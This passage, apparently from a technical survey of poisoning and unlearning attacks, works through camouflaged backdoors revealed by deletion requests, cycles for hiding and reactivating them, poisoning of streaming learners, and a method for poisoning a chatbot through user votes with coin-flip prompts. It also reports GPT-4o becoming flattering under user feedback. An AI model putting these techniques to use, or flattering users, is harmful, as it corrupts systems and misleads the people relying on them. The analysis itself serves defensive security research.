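The attacker on the image site can pick the week of the deletion but can't control who else deletes photos that Friday. Other users' deletions hardly matter under exact unlearning, but they can matter a great deal under approximate unlearning. Huang and colleagues mixed the 200 camouflage images with randomly chosen clean ones and used GBU to delete them all at once. The attack's success rate after deletion was 83.60% for the camouflage alone, 53.50% for a batch of 2,000, and 19.71% for a batch of 5,000, which is slightly lower than when the backdoor was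 still hidden. With PUMA, the success rate for the largest batch was 67.13%. An attacker who suspects that the operator uses a method like GBU would therefore do better to delete the camouflage in a week when few other photos are being deleted.

The operator may also be able to remove the activated backdoor by cleaning the model afterwards. After full retraining had activated the patch trigger, ordinary fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 10.14%. With Narcissus, a more sophisticated trigger designed by other researchers, the rate fell only from 96.29% to 90.45%.

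### Switching the attack off again

An attacker who expects an audit, or who wants to use a backdoor only occasionally, would benefit from being able to hide it again. Huang and colleagues activate their backdoor once and leave it active, but the linear-loss example shows that an attacker could, in principle, hide and reactivate a backdoor repeatedly.

The following is a derivation, not an experiment, and it assumes that the site accepts every addition and deletion, that the operator retrains from scratch after each round, and that nobody else changes the data. It reuses the filter, the four clean photos and the target picture at (1, 2) from the earlier example, so the picture's score is θ₁ + 2θ₂ and a positive score means "unsafe". A poison photo at (0, 3) labeled "safe" adds 3θ₂ to the total loss, and a camouflage photo at the same position labeled "unsafe" subtracts 3θ₂.

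| Round | Update | Attacker's net contribution to the loss | θ | Score of the picture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | (4, 0) | 4 | unsafe |
| 1 | add poison and camouflage | 3θ₂ − 3θ₂ = 0 | (4, 0) | 4 | unsafe |
| 2 | delete the camouflage | 3θ₂ | (4, −3) | −2 | safe |
| 3 | add fresh camouflage | 3θ₂ − 3θ₂ = 0 | (4, 0) | 4 | unsafe |
| 4 | delete the fresh camouflage | 3θ₂ | (4, −3) | −2 | safe |

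The attacker can repeat this cycle indefinitely, uploading and deleting one camouflage photo each time while the poison stays in place. The new camouflage doesn't have to be the same photo, which would help if the site blocked repeat uploads. For example, three photos at (0, 1) labeled "unsafe" also contribute −3θ₂.

Part of this argument also holds for neural networks. If the attacker uploads exactly the same camouflage in round 3 as in round 1, and the honest data hasn't changed, the two training sets are identical, so retraining from scratch draws from the same distribution of models both times. In Huang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 setting, the success rate should therefore alternate between roughly 22% and 100%.

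Repetition would reduce the chance of success more for the less reliable attacks. Di and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18 worked in three of five trials. If the failures come from chance in each training run, two complete cycles would both succeed about 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If they come from badly made images, a set that works once should keep working, and the chance that both cycles succeed would stay near 60%.

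On a working site, the honest data does change, which weakens the poison even in the linear example. Suppose that before round 4 other users add two more unsafe photos at (1, 0) and two more safe ones at (−1, 0). Then θ₁ rises to 8, and after the deletion the picture scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the filter still rejects it. A second poison photo at (0, 3) would lower the score to −4, but the attacker would need more camouflage to hide both.

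Deep networks add a further difficulty because a photo's gradient depends on the model's parameters, and the attacker has fitted the camouflage to one particular model. As honest data arrives, the operator's retrained model may move away from that one, and the camouflage may stop matching the poison. With a linear score and a linear loss, the gradient doesn't depend on the parameters, so camouflage that cancels the poison once always cancels it. For deep networks, there is some evidence that the camouflage need not match the poison closely. When Huang and colleagues tried several combinations of substitute and target architectures on CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 16% and 28% before deletion and between 75% and 90% after deletion with PUMA. These tests changed the architecture but not the data.

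The attack in this example fails if the operator trains incrementally. Suppose the operator takes one gradient step of size 1 on each new photo, and responds to a deletion by erasing the photo from the database. In round 1, the steps for the poison and the camouflage cancel. Erasing the camouflage in round 2 doesn't change the parameters, so the picture still scores 4. In round 3, the fresh camouflage moves θ to (4, 3) and raises the score to 10. Erasing it in round 4 doesn't lower the score, so the picture ends up further from passing than before the attack began.

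An incremental operator who also uses approximate unlearning falls somewhere between these cases. The unlearning method may reverse the camouflage's effect too little or too much, and these errors could build up over successive cycles.

### Renewing a fading backdoor

Incremental training also tends to weaken the effect of poison over time. Each new batch of honest data changes the parameters, and the model gradually loses associations that the new data doesn't reinforce. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it destroys useful knowledge, but it affects backdoors too. Full retraining on all the stored data avoids this forgetting because every run includes the poison, although the poison's share of the data shrinks as honest data is added.

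Huang and colleagues tested whether a deletion could revive a fading backdoor. They trained a model on a series of data batches, each 30% the size of the original training set, with 20 passes (epochs) per batch. The first ten batches were clean. The attacker then added 400 poison images across batches 11 and 12, and 200 camouflage images in batch 11. All later batches were clean. One test used CIFAR-10 images, and the other used handwritten digits rotated by different angles so that the data distribution changed over time.

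A backdoor without camouflage fell below a 50% success rate about 20 epochs after the last poison arrived. The camouflaged backdoor faded similarly. When its success rate reached 50%, Huang and colleagues deleted the camouflage using either GBU or LIRF, a method that fine-tunes the model on the deleted images with random labels. The success rate jumped to a new peak, stayed around 70% to 80%, and took about 80 epochs to fall below 50% again. They describe this as a fourfold gain in persistence. If each batch were a week of uploads, the attacker would have about four weeks instead of one.

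The test shows that a deletion can strengthen a backdoor in a model that continues to learn, which the two-round experiments could not show. It doesn't show that a backdoor can stay hidden until the attacker needs it. The success rate had fallen to 50% before the deletion, so the backdoor had already been working for some time before the deletion was supposed to activate it. This is probably because the second poisoned batch contained no camouflage.

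The fourfold figure also comes from comparing an attacker who acts again with one who does nothing more. Huang and colleagues don't report a better control, in which the attacker with the ordinary backdoor adds 200 new poison images when the other attacker deletes 200 camouflage images. Without that control, we can't rule out that deleting camouflage might be no better than adding more poison, although it has the advantage that the attacker uploads nothing suspicious at the time. They also didn't renew the backdoor a second time. To do so, the attacker would have to add new camouflage, which would suppress the backdoor for a while, and then delete that too.

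An attacker with more control over training can make a backdoor last without renewing it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) studied models that learn tasks one after another. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, planted backdoors in the first task and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. With one common training method, three established backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, and their success rates declined as training went on. The paper's two new attacks averaged 90% and 92%, with little decline.

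Guo and colleagues' attacks exploit neurons that hardly change as a network learns new tasks. After the first task, they selected the 200 neurons that mattered most for it and 200 random ones. Over the later tasks, the important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random neurons' weights by 0.36. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, so training on a new task barely changed the old task's key neurons. An attacker who ties the trigger to those neurons gets a backdoor that later training rarely disturbs. When Guo and colleagues tied the trigger to random neurons instead, the backdoor failed from the second task onwards.

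The attacker must control the training of one whole task to place the trigger so precisely. In Guo and colleagues' other attack, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss in every task. Someone who only uploads photos to the image site can do neither. These attacks are a more realistic danger for an operator who starts from a model or code that a stranger has published. Guo and colleagues did not test deletions, so they did not establish whether an attacker could hide such a backdoor with camouflage and release it later.

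### Watching the model

Huang and colleagues propose an adaptive form of their attack, in which the attacker keeps testing the model on images with the trigger and requests the deletion when the success rate is about to drop below a chosen threshold. In their continuous-training tests, the deletion came when the rate reached 50%, and they report that an earlier deletion gives a stronger backdoor. The attacker therefore benefits from good information about the model.

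They don't examine the drawbacks of gathering this information. Fifty test images are enough for a usable estimate. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be within 14 percentage points of it about 95% of the time. But on the image site each test is an upload, and moderators label some of the uploads for the next training set. An unsafe photo that contains the trigger and that a moderator has correctly labeled "unsafe" is a camouflage point. An attacker who tests the backdoor too often could therefore suppress it. The photos belong to the attacker's accounts, so the attacker would delete them as part of the next activation. This is an inference from how camouflage works.

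Published models could also help the attacker keep the camouflage up to date. If new honest data has spoiled the match, the attacker could copy the current model, or build a substitute from its answers, and craft new camouflage for it. This is also an inference, because Huang and colleagues prepare all their camouflage in advance.

### Many accounts

An account that uploads 200 similar photos and later deletes them all on the same day looks suspicious, so the attacker could divide the photos among 50 accounts and spread the deletions over several weeks. Because the unlearning method doesn't use information about who owns each photo, experiments that split one attacker's deletions into batches also show how deletions from many accounts would affect the model.

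Under full retraining, the attacker benefits from withdrawing the camouflage gradually, because most of the effect comes with the last few requests and the operator would see little change in the weeks before. In Huang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 setting, the success rate was 32.81% after the attacker had deleted half the camouflage, 52.27% after 70%, 86.92% after 90%, and 100% after all of it. But an operator who blocked or delayed a fifth of the requests would hold the success rate to about 71%.

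With approximate unlearning, the path is much less regular. Huang and colleagues deleted the 200 camouflage images in four batches of 50 and measured the success rate after each:

| Method | Before | After 50 | After 100 | After 150 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBU | 21.94% | 51.45% | 17.15% | 24.40% | 76.99% |
| PUMA | 21.94% | 25.91% | 41.38% | 82.18% | 76.68% |

With GBU, the first batch of requests partly activated the backdoor, and the second deactivated it. Huang and colleagues don't explain this unintended result. It suggests that an attacker who spreads requests over several rounds of approximate unlearning can't count on the backdoor staying hidden between rounds or appearing when planned.

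These experiments didn't test whether the extra accounts would keep the operator from noticing, which also depends on what the operator checks. Huang and colleagues tested two screens that inspect the photos in deletion requests, so changing a photo's owner doesn't affect either one. The first measures how uncertain the model is about a photo. When set to reject 10% of honest requests, it let through enough camouflage deletions for the attack to reach a 73.20% success rate on CIFAR-10 under full retraining. The second works only with SISA and compares the predictions of the separate models. With three shards, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.68% on GTSRB, but only from 99.98% to 92.09% on CIFAR-10.

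With several accounts, an attacker can also keep one copy of a photo in the training set while deleting another. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this, in which the attacker copies some of another user's training data, adds the copies, has them deleted, and then accuses the operator of failing to unlearn them. In a test with 600 copied CIFAR-10 images carrying a backdoor trigger, the trigger still worked on 99.96% of the deleted copies after full retraining.

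This result is better described as a failure of the test than as a failure of retraining, the gold standard of unlearning, which is how Ye and colleagues present it. Retraining did remove the copies, but the model learned the same thing from the originals, which were still in the training set. For the comparison, they had also put the trigger on the originals, which an attacker can't normally do to a stranger's photos. Their set-up better fits an attacker with two accounts, who could remove the poison from one account when the operator demands it and keep the backdoor working through the other.

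An operator can search for exact copies, so Ye and colleagues also made disguised ones. They trained a network to turn an original photo x into a copy x′ by minimising

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ − λ‖x′ − x‖₁,

where E extracts the features that a classifier relies on and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result has nearly the same features as the original but different pixels. In their tests the operator refused to delete anything that a duplicate detector flagged. The detector caught the exact copies but missed disguised ones.

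The damage was far greater when the operator unlearned by relabeling, or fine-tuning the model on the deleted photos with random wrong labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.62% to between 11% and 13%, close to random guessing among ten classes, whether or not the operator ran the detector against disguised copies. The main results don't include a run that unlearns 600 ordinary photos by relabeling, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the duplicates and how much from the crude unlearning method.

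### When the accounts are participants in training

In federated learning, a central server combines the participants' changes to the shared model over many rounds, so an attacker who takes part can contribute repeatedly before asking to be forgotten. Lu and colleagues' federated attack works this way. According to Li and colleagues, camouflage suppresses the backdoor during training, and legitimate unlearning requests bring it back. The camouflage has to keep working through many rounds of combined updates from other people, which is closer to the image site's situation than a single training run is. But the backdoor still only goes from hidden to active, and the attack doesn't hide it again.

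In an attack by Ye and colleagues, a malicious participant responds in every round with a copy of the shared model it has just received, and at the end asks the server to unlearn everything it sent. Because those contributions resemble the whole model, removing them can destroy it. When the server used gradient ascent, an unlearning method that increases the loss, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.18% to 18.46%. When the server checked for duplicates, disguised copies still reduced accuracy to 43.10%.

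When the server instead retrained without the malicious participant, accuracy was 97.82%. The attack therefore depends on the server using a less demanding method than retraining, and Ye and colleagues point out that retraining is often impractical with many participants. As with relabeling, their main results don't show how gradient ascent affects the model when an honest participant leaves.

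## How does poisoning change when the model learns from a stream?

Even if nobody ever deleted a photo, the image site's filter would be open to attacks that can't happen to a model trained once. Suppose the operator trains it incrementally, one upload at a time. Write θₜ for the filter's parameters after t uploads and zₜ for the next upload. Then

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ),

where F is the update rule, such as one gradient step on the new photo. Everything the filter retains from earlier uploads is in θₜ.

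Unlike an adaptive attacker, a static attacker chooses every poison point and its place in the stream before training starts. A static attacker can still exploit the order in which points arrive, so the difference between the two attackers' results isn't simply the value of seeing the model.

The simplest learner of this kind is a running mean of numbers:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ.

With a step size η of 0.01, each new arrival reduces the weight of every earlier point by 1%, so a point that arrived 300 steps ago counts for about 5% as much as the newest one. An attacker who wants the mean to be wrong on a particular day therefore does best to upload just before it, which requires no knowledge of the model. Observing the model helps when the attacker can't predict its state, either because other people's uploads are uncertain or because the operator rejects some points.

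### A screen that moves with the mean

If the operator accepted every point, an attacker could move the mean any distance with a single large enough value. Suppose instead that the operator accepts a point only if it lies within a distance r of some centre. Suppose also that all honest points are at 0, the mean starts at 0, and the attacker supplies a share α of the arriving points.

If the centre stays at 0, the attacker does best by submitting r every time. The average arriving point is then αr, and the mean settles there. The mean also settles at αr if the centre follows the mean but the attacker fixed all its points at r in advance.

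Now let the centre follow the mean, as an operator might want when uploads change over time, and let the attacker see the mean before each upload. The attacker submits θ + r, the furthest point that the screen accepts. On average, each arrival changes the mean by

η[αr − (1 − α)θ].

The first term is the attacker's push and the second is the pull of the honest points. They balance at θ = αr/(1 − α), provided that the screen still accepts honest points. With r = 1, the mean settles at these values:

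| Attacker's share α | Attack points fixed at 1 | Attack points always 1 ahead of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | no limit |

For α = 0.6, the formula gives 1.5, but the mean never settles there. With η = 0.01, it passes 1 after about 275 arrivals. The honest points at 0 are now more than 1 away from the mean, so the screen rejects them. From then on, the screen accepts only the attacker's points, and each one moves the mean by 0.01. Moving it from 1 to 10 takes 900 more attack points.

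The formula gives one half as the share the attacker needs, but the table shows averages, and by chance the attack can succeed with a smaller share. At α = 0.45, the mean stays around 0.82, typically varying by about 0.09. Eventually a run of attack points will push it past 1, and the honest points can't bring it back.

About half of the gain from 0.20 to 0.25 comes from ordering the attack points, and the rest comes from watching the mean. The points have to rise gradually from 1 to 1.25, since the screen would reject a point at 1.25 at the start. An attacker who knows α, η and the honest data can predict the mean's path fairly well and write down a rising sequence in advance. If the attacker stays 0.1 inside the predicted limit to allow for chance, the mean would reach about 0.225. An attacker who watches the mean doesn't need that margin and can bring it to 0.25.

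Kloft and Laskov derived a limit of the same form in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They studied a detector that flags network traffic too far from a moving centre, and an attacker who drags the centre until a chosen piece of malicious traffic looks normal. Their limit of α/(1 − α) times the radius also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest traffic.

### From known streams to unknown ones

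Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied how an attacker can exploit the order in which training points arrive. Their attacker knows the training method and the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter a limited number of points. The victim is a linear classifier that takes one gradient step on each of 400 points. The attacker targets only the final classifier in one version, and the total error of all the classifiers produced along the way in the other.

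The attacker has to decide which points to alter and how to alter them. Wang and Chaudhuri tried three strategies: altering whichever point currently has the most effect, altering the best unbroken block of points, and altering the first few points followed by others at regular intervals. On images of digits, images of footwear and spam emails, the best of these did more damage than simple label flipping and more than an attack designed for a fixed dataset, whose points went into the stream at random positions. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the fixed-dataset attack also used a different method to make its points.

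When only the final classifier mattered and the step size was constant or shrank slowly, the first two strategies altered points near the end of the stream. When every classifier counted, they mostly chose earlier points. When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/t, they chose the start whether the final classifier or every classifier counted, because the hundredth point then gets a step only a hundredth as large as the first. Learners with this rapidly shrinking step were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent classifiers so that no small group of points matters too much, but they leave testing this defence to others.

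Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the future. Their attacker sees the current model and the incoming point, and can alter that point before the learner receives it. They treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a boat in unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker pays a cost

g = λ × (distance between the model and the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration),

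where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The attacker wants the lowest total over time, with later costs counting slightly less.

The attacker plans ahead by simulating the next h points, sampled from those seen so far, and working out the best alterations for all of them. The attacker then makes only the first alteration, looks at the result and plans again. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (learning from trial and error) to train a neural network to choose the alterations.

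In their simplest test, the learner tracks the centres of two groups of numbers, which are really at −1 and 1. Its estimates start at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants to move them to −3 and 3. These are the total costs over 500 steps:

| Attacker | Sees the current model | Plans ahead | Knows future points | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 3,643 |
| Greedy | yes | no | no | 3,372 |
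| Planner | yes | yes | no | 1,265 |
| Trained network | yes | yes | no | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | can calculate it | yes | yes | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker optimises only for the current step. Seeing the model helped this attacker little, as it did just 7% better than no attack. The planner came within 1% of the clairvoyant attacker, so knowing the future added almost nothing once the attacker could see the model and plan. No attacker in the comparison planned without being able to see or calculate the model, so how much seeing the model contributed to the planner's success is unknown.

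Ten further tasks with real data gave similar results. On seven of them, a planner that looked 80 steps ahead matched the clairvoyant attacker. On the other three, a 24-hour limit on computing time restricted the planner to 20 steps, and the trained network did better. The successful attackers generally made large alterations early and then small ones to hold the model in place.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker's total cost rises when the attacker doesn't know the true data distribution. If ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the distribution, C is the highest possible cost per step and γ is the discount factor per step, the increase is at most γCε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this limit equals 9,900Cε. The total cost cannot exceed 100C, so the limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better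 evidence that the attacker can manage without knowing the distribution.

These attackers alter other people's points, whereas an account holder on the image site can only add new ones, as in the running-mean example.

### Preparing a sudden collapse

An attacker who does a little damage at every step risks discovery, because the operator can see accuracy falling and stop the training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy nearly normal until a single update destroys it.

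When a model takes a gradient step of size β on a batch S, its loss on a separate validation set V changes by approximately

−β ∇L(V) · ∇L(S).

Normally the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. In the preparation phase, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels in many successive batches to steer the parameters towards a region where the two gradients point in opposite directions, while keeping the validation loss within a set margin. The next step on S then makes the model worse. Pang and colleagues call S the trigger batch, though it contains no backdoor trigger and can consist entirely of unaltered photos with correct labels.

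A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, and then for 1,000 more on poisoned batches of 100 images, still had 82.09% accuracy. One update on an unaltered batch then cut accuracy to 27.66%. By comparison, a single poisoned batch without any preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. The two attacks didn't involve equal effort, since the prepared one used 1,000 poisoned batches and the other used one. But the prepared attack shows that an attacker can build up damage over a long period while accuracy looks healthy.

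The attacker needs a great deal of control. In this experiment, the attacker altered every image in the preparation phase, although these were only 4.76% of all the images the model processed. The attacker also saw the parameters at every step and knew the trigger batch in advance. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later study on detecting the attack, says the attack differs from ordinary poisoning mainly in this interaction with training. A participant in federated learning receives the model regularly, and Pang and colleagues adapted the attack to that setting. Someone who only uploads photos to the image site would find the attack much harder to carry out.

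An operator who tests every version before release, as Cursor does, should catch the collapse. But restoring the previous version may not be enough, because the attacker has already prepared that version's parameters. The operator would have to go back to a version from before the preparation began, and could not tell from the accuracy record when that was.

### A limit on what any adaptive attacker can do

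Testing particular attacks can't rule out a stronger one. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead compute robustness certificates, which are upper limits on the damage any adaptive attacker can do. They say earlier certificates covered only static attackers.

The certificate assumes that each arriving point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability α, and that honest points are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution. The attacker may see the entire history of the data and the model, but must choose points from a fixed set of allowed values. The certificate limits only the long-run average damage, so the damage could be much greater at particular moments.

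Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ,

average damage ≤ max { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) },

where E is the expected value and the maximum is over all possible parameters θ and all allowed attack points. To see why, add up the expression in braces over many steps. The λ(θ′) added at one step cancels the λ(θ) subtracted at the next, which leaves the total damage plus two end terms. Dividing by the number of steps makes the end terms negligible. No step can exceed the maximum, so the average can't either.

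The running mean shows how this works. Let honest points be at 0, let attack points a lie between −1 and 1, and measure damage by θ². Choosing λ(θ) = θ²/η turns the expression in braces into

−(1 − η)θ² + 2(1 − η)αθa + ηαa².

This is largest when a = 1 and θ = α, where it equals α² + ηα(1 − α). For α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.0416, a typical distance of about 0.204. An attacker who submits 1 every time produces an average squared error of 0.0408, so the certificate is nearly exact.

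It matches the 0.20 in the earlier table and does not cover the 0.25. The set of allowed attack points has to stay fixed, but the attacker's range can move when the screen is centred on the mean. An operator with a moving screen could add a fixed outer boundary and certify against every point inside it, but the guarantee would be weaker.

If the function λ is chosen poorly, the limit is valid but too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues consider only quadratic functions and use an optimiser to find the best one. For estimating a mean, this is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Linear classifiers are harder because the update depends on whether the model already classifies each point with enough margin. Bose and colleagues replace these yes-or-no conditions with looser constraints, so the calculated limit may be higher but remains valid.

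The operator can use the certificate to choose training settings. Bose and colleagues select the step size and the strength of regularisation (a pull of the parameters towards zero) that minimise

clean loss + κ × certified damage,

where κ says how much the operator cares about attacks. The running mean shows why there is a price. Regularisation of strength σ divides the value at which the mean settles by 1 + σ. With σ = 0.25, a static attacker with a 20% share moves the mean from 0 to 0.16 instead of 0.20. But if the honest points were at 1, the mean would settle at 0.8 with no attacker at all.

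In the image experiments, the learner had to separate two classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, using 30 numbers extracted from each picture. The attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the points. Three simulated attacks all did less damage than the certificates allowed, as they must if the certificates are valid. The gap could mean that the certificates are loose or that the attacks were weak. Bose and colleagues also certified a linear model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness, and found that badly chosen settings left it much more exposed. They don't separately report how much clean accuracy their chosen settings sacrifice.

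Bose and colleagues' result for estimating a mean is hard to accept as it stands. Their defence adds random noise to every update, and they report much lower error under attack with the defence than without it. But an attacker who sees the full history can work out where the estimated mean would be without the noise and submit the same points as before. The noise then adds its own error, so it can't reduce the worst-case squared error. The reported improvement may only mean that the simulated attacker handled the noise badly. Bose and colleagues also count only the latest step's noise when they calculate how much error the defence adds when there is no attack. Including the noise left over from earlier steps makes that added error about 50 times larger at η = 0.01.

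They leave deep networks to future work, so no certificate of this kind covers the image site's filter, if it is a neural network, or a chatbot trained on its users' votes.

### Poisoning a language model with votes

A user who votes on a chatbot's answers has less control over the training data than someone who uploads a photo. The user chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer that the company later trains on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can still get the model to write a false answer. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement if it lands heads or a false one if it lands tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears.

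The coin keeps the two answers about equally likely. The attacker needs the model to give the false answer sometimes, so that there is something to upvote, but not always, because then the upvote would teach the model little. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave it 47% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

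For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, another model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, including 200 from the attacker. They used KTO, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They then removed the coin flip and asked the model about the subject. In one test it chose between a true and a false statement (or safe and unsafe code), and in the other it answered freely.

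| Attacker's content | Choice between two answers | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, presented as real | 5% before, 65% after | no lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | no lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The coin-flip prompt alone raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement about the invented animal from 5% to 51%. A model with no preference would choose it half the time, so the prompt mostly removed the model's preference for the true statement. The rate reached 65% when the attacker also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompt.

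When the model answered freely, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, the two attacks on facts failed even with 2,000 attack examples out of 5,000. A preliminary run with 5,000 attack examples out of 10,000 produced false content in 16% of answers. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in most of the programs the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing tendency than to override facts it has learned. Cursor's models also learn from users' reactions to code, but nobody has shown this attack against them.

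The number of attack examples mattered more than their share. With 100 attack examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, whereas an attacker with a 1% share could move the running mean by only about 0.01. The ordinary examples were general feedback, not corrections of the false claim, and Hillel and colleagues propose that such feedback mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel the attack. In the running-mean example, α should then be the attacker's share of the feedback on the targeted subject, which could be close to 1 if the subject is obscure. On a popular subject, honest users would presumably downvote the false answer, but the experiment included no such feedback.

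The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% on the two-answer test, relative to the original model, and 5% in free answers. These are far lower than the figures for KTO, although the researchers describe the two methods' results as comparable.

These experiments trained the model on a simulated log of users' votes rather than following a live service through successive updates. They therefore don't show what an attacker could achieve by checking each new version and voting again wherever the model had not learned the false claim. Commercial services may also have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

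### When honest feedback does the damage

Feedback can make a model worse even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode as an example of a known risk of learning from users, but their own attack has succeeded only in the laboratory, on much smaller models.

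In the running-mean example, this corresponds to honest points whose average differs from the value the operator wants. If the operator wants 0, but users like flattery enough to put the average vote at 0.3, the mean settles at 0.3 even with α = 0. Collecting more votes doesn't help, and a screen that follows the mean will accept them all. An operator can undo an attack by finding the attacker's accounts and retraining without their votes, but correcting an honest bias requires a measure of quality other than votes.

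The operator may not be able to tell an attack from an honest bias by the votes alone. Hundreds of upvotes from a few accounts on one obscure subject would suggest an attack, while a slow change across all subjects would suggest an honest bias. But a large group of people who sincerely believe a false claim could cast the same votes as an attacker with many accounts.

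## How much damage can deletion requests do on their own?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker planted something in the training data and then used deletion to complete the attack. An attacker could also try to make the image site's filter worse with deletion requests alone. The requests may name unaltered photos from the training set, or they may contain altered photos or photos that the operator never trained on. They may also be valid requests that an approximate unlearning method handles badly, because there are so many of them or because the attacker has picked photos that the method can't remove cleanly.

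### Deleting genuine points

Random deletions do little damage if the operator retrains the model from scratch. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) randomly deleted between 5% and 30% of the training data from three image collections, and the fully retrained models lost almost no accuracy. With SISA, accuracy fell steadily as the shards shrank.

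People don't delete their data at random, and an attacker certainly wouldn't, but researchers often test unlearning on random deletions like these. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, study how much a requester can raise a model's error with a fixed number of deletions, and how that depends on what the requester knows. As before, requesters are either adaptive or nonadaptive, but here a nonadaptive requester may look at the first model before writing out the list of deletions.

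Cianfarani and Cohen also distinguish collective requesters from individual ones. A collective requester chooses deletions with knowledge of the whole training set. Individual requesters decide alone. Each applies a fixed scoring rule to their own data and the published models, and the person with the highest score deletes first. On the image site, users are individual requesters if they each react to how the filter treats their own photos. A union of photographers that pools its members' photos and decides which to withdraw comes closer to a collective requester.

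Cianfarani and Cohen compare these requesters on a deliberately simple learning problem. Photos come in groups, and all photos in a group are identical and share a label. The filter memorises the label of every group in its training set and guesses at random for any other group. Deleting a group's photos therefore has no effect until the last one is gone, when the error rises by p/2, where p is the group's share of new uploads. The increase is p/2 because the filter's guesses are wrong half the time.

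The requester now faces a knapsack problem, which is to pack the most total value into a bag of limited capacity. Each item is a group of photos with value p and weight equal to the number of photos in it, and the capacity is the number of deletions allowed. A collective requester knows all the weights, while an individual requester knows only their averages.

Suppose two groups each supply half of all uploads. The number of photos each group has in the training set is random, with an average of 10,000 and a typical variation of 100, and the requester may delete up to 10,000 photos. Each group then has about a one-half chance, independent of the other, of being small enough to wipe out. Wiping out a group adds ½ × ½ = 1/4 to the error, and the requester never has enough deletions to wipe out both.

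| Groups small enough to wipe out | Probability | Added error, collective | Added error, individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only one | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 on average |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The results differ only in the middle row, where a collective requester picks the smaller group and an individual one has to guess. The ratio of 3/16 to 1/8 is 1.5, so knowing the training set can give an advantage of at least that factor. Seeing each updated model doesn't help the individual requester here, because once some photos from a group have been deleted, finishing that group is always more likely to succeed than starting on the other.

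Cianfarani and Cohen leave open how large this ratio can get, but adding groups to their example suggests that it has no upper limit. With two groups, if q is the probability that a given group is small enough, the collective requester succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)² and the individual one with probability q, so the ratio is 2 − q. Allowing fewer deletions lowers q and moves the ratio towards 2. With ten equal groups and q = 0.1, the ratio is about 6.5. Allowing 10,300 deletions in the two-group example raises q to about 0.999, and the advantage almost vanishes. Knowing the data therefore matters most to an attacker who has barely enough deletions, which in the two-group example means half the training set.

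An individual requester can do more damage by adapting to how the model responds, though the known gain is small. Cianfarani and Cohen's example has three groups, with about 20, 21 and 9 photos on average, and 40 deletions. The requester deletes one of the large groups first and sees when the model's accuracy drops, which reveals how many photos the group contained. If it was small, enough deletions remain to try the other large group; otherwise, the group averaging 9 photos is the better choice. This does about 1.064 times as much damage as fixing the order in advance. Cianfarani and Cohen found these numbers by computer search, so larger gaps may exist.

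### Why watching can't help an optimal attacker

A collective requester gains nothing by adapting its requests to the published models if the operator retrains from scratch after every update. The final model depends only on the data left after the deletions and on fresh randomness. The requester knows the original training set, so it can work out the expected damage from every possible set of deletions before sending the first request. The models published along the way contain no further information about which set is best.

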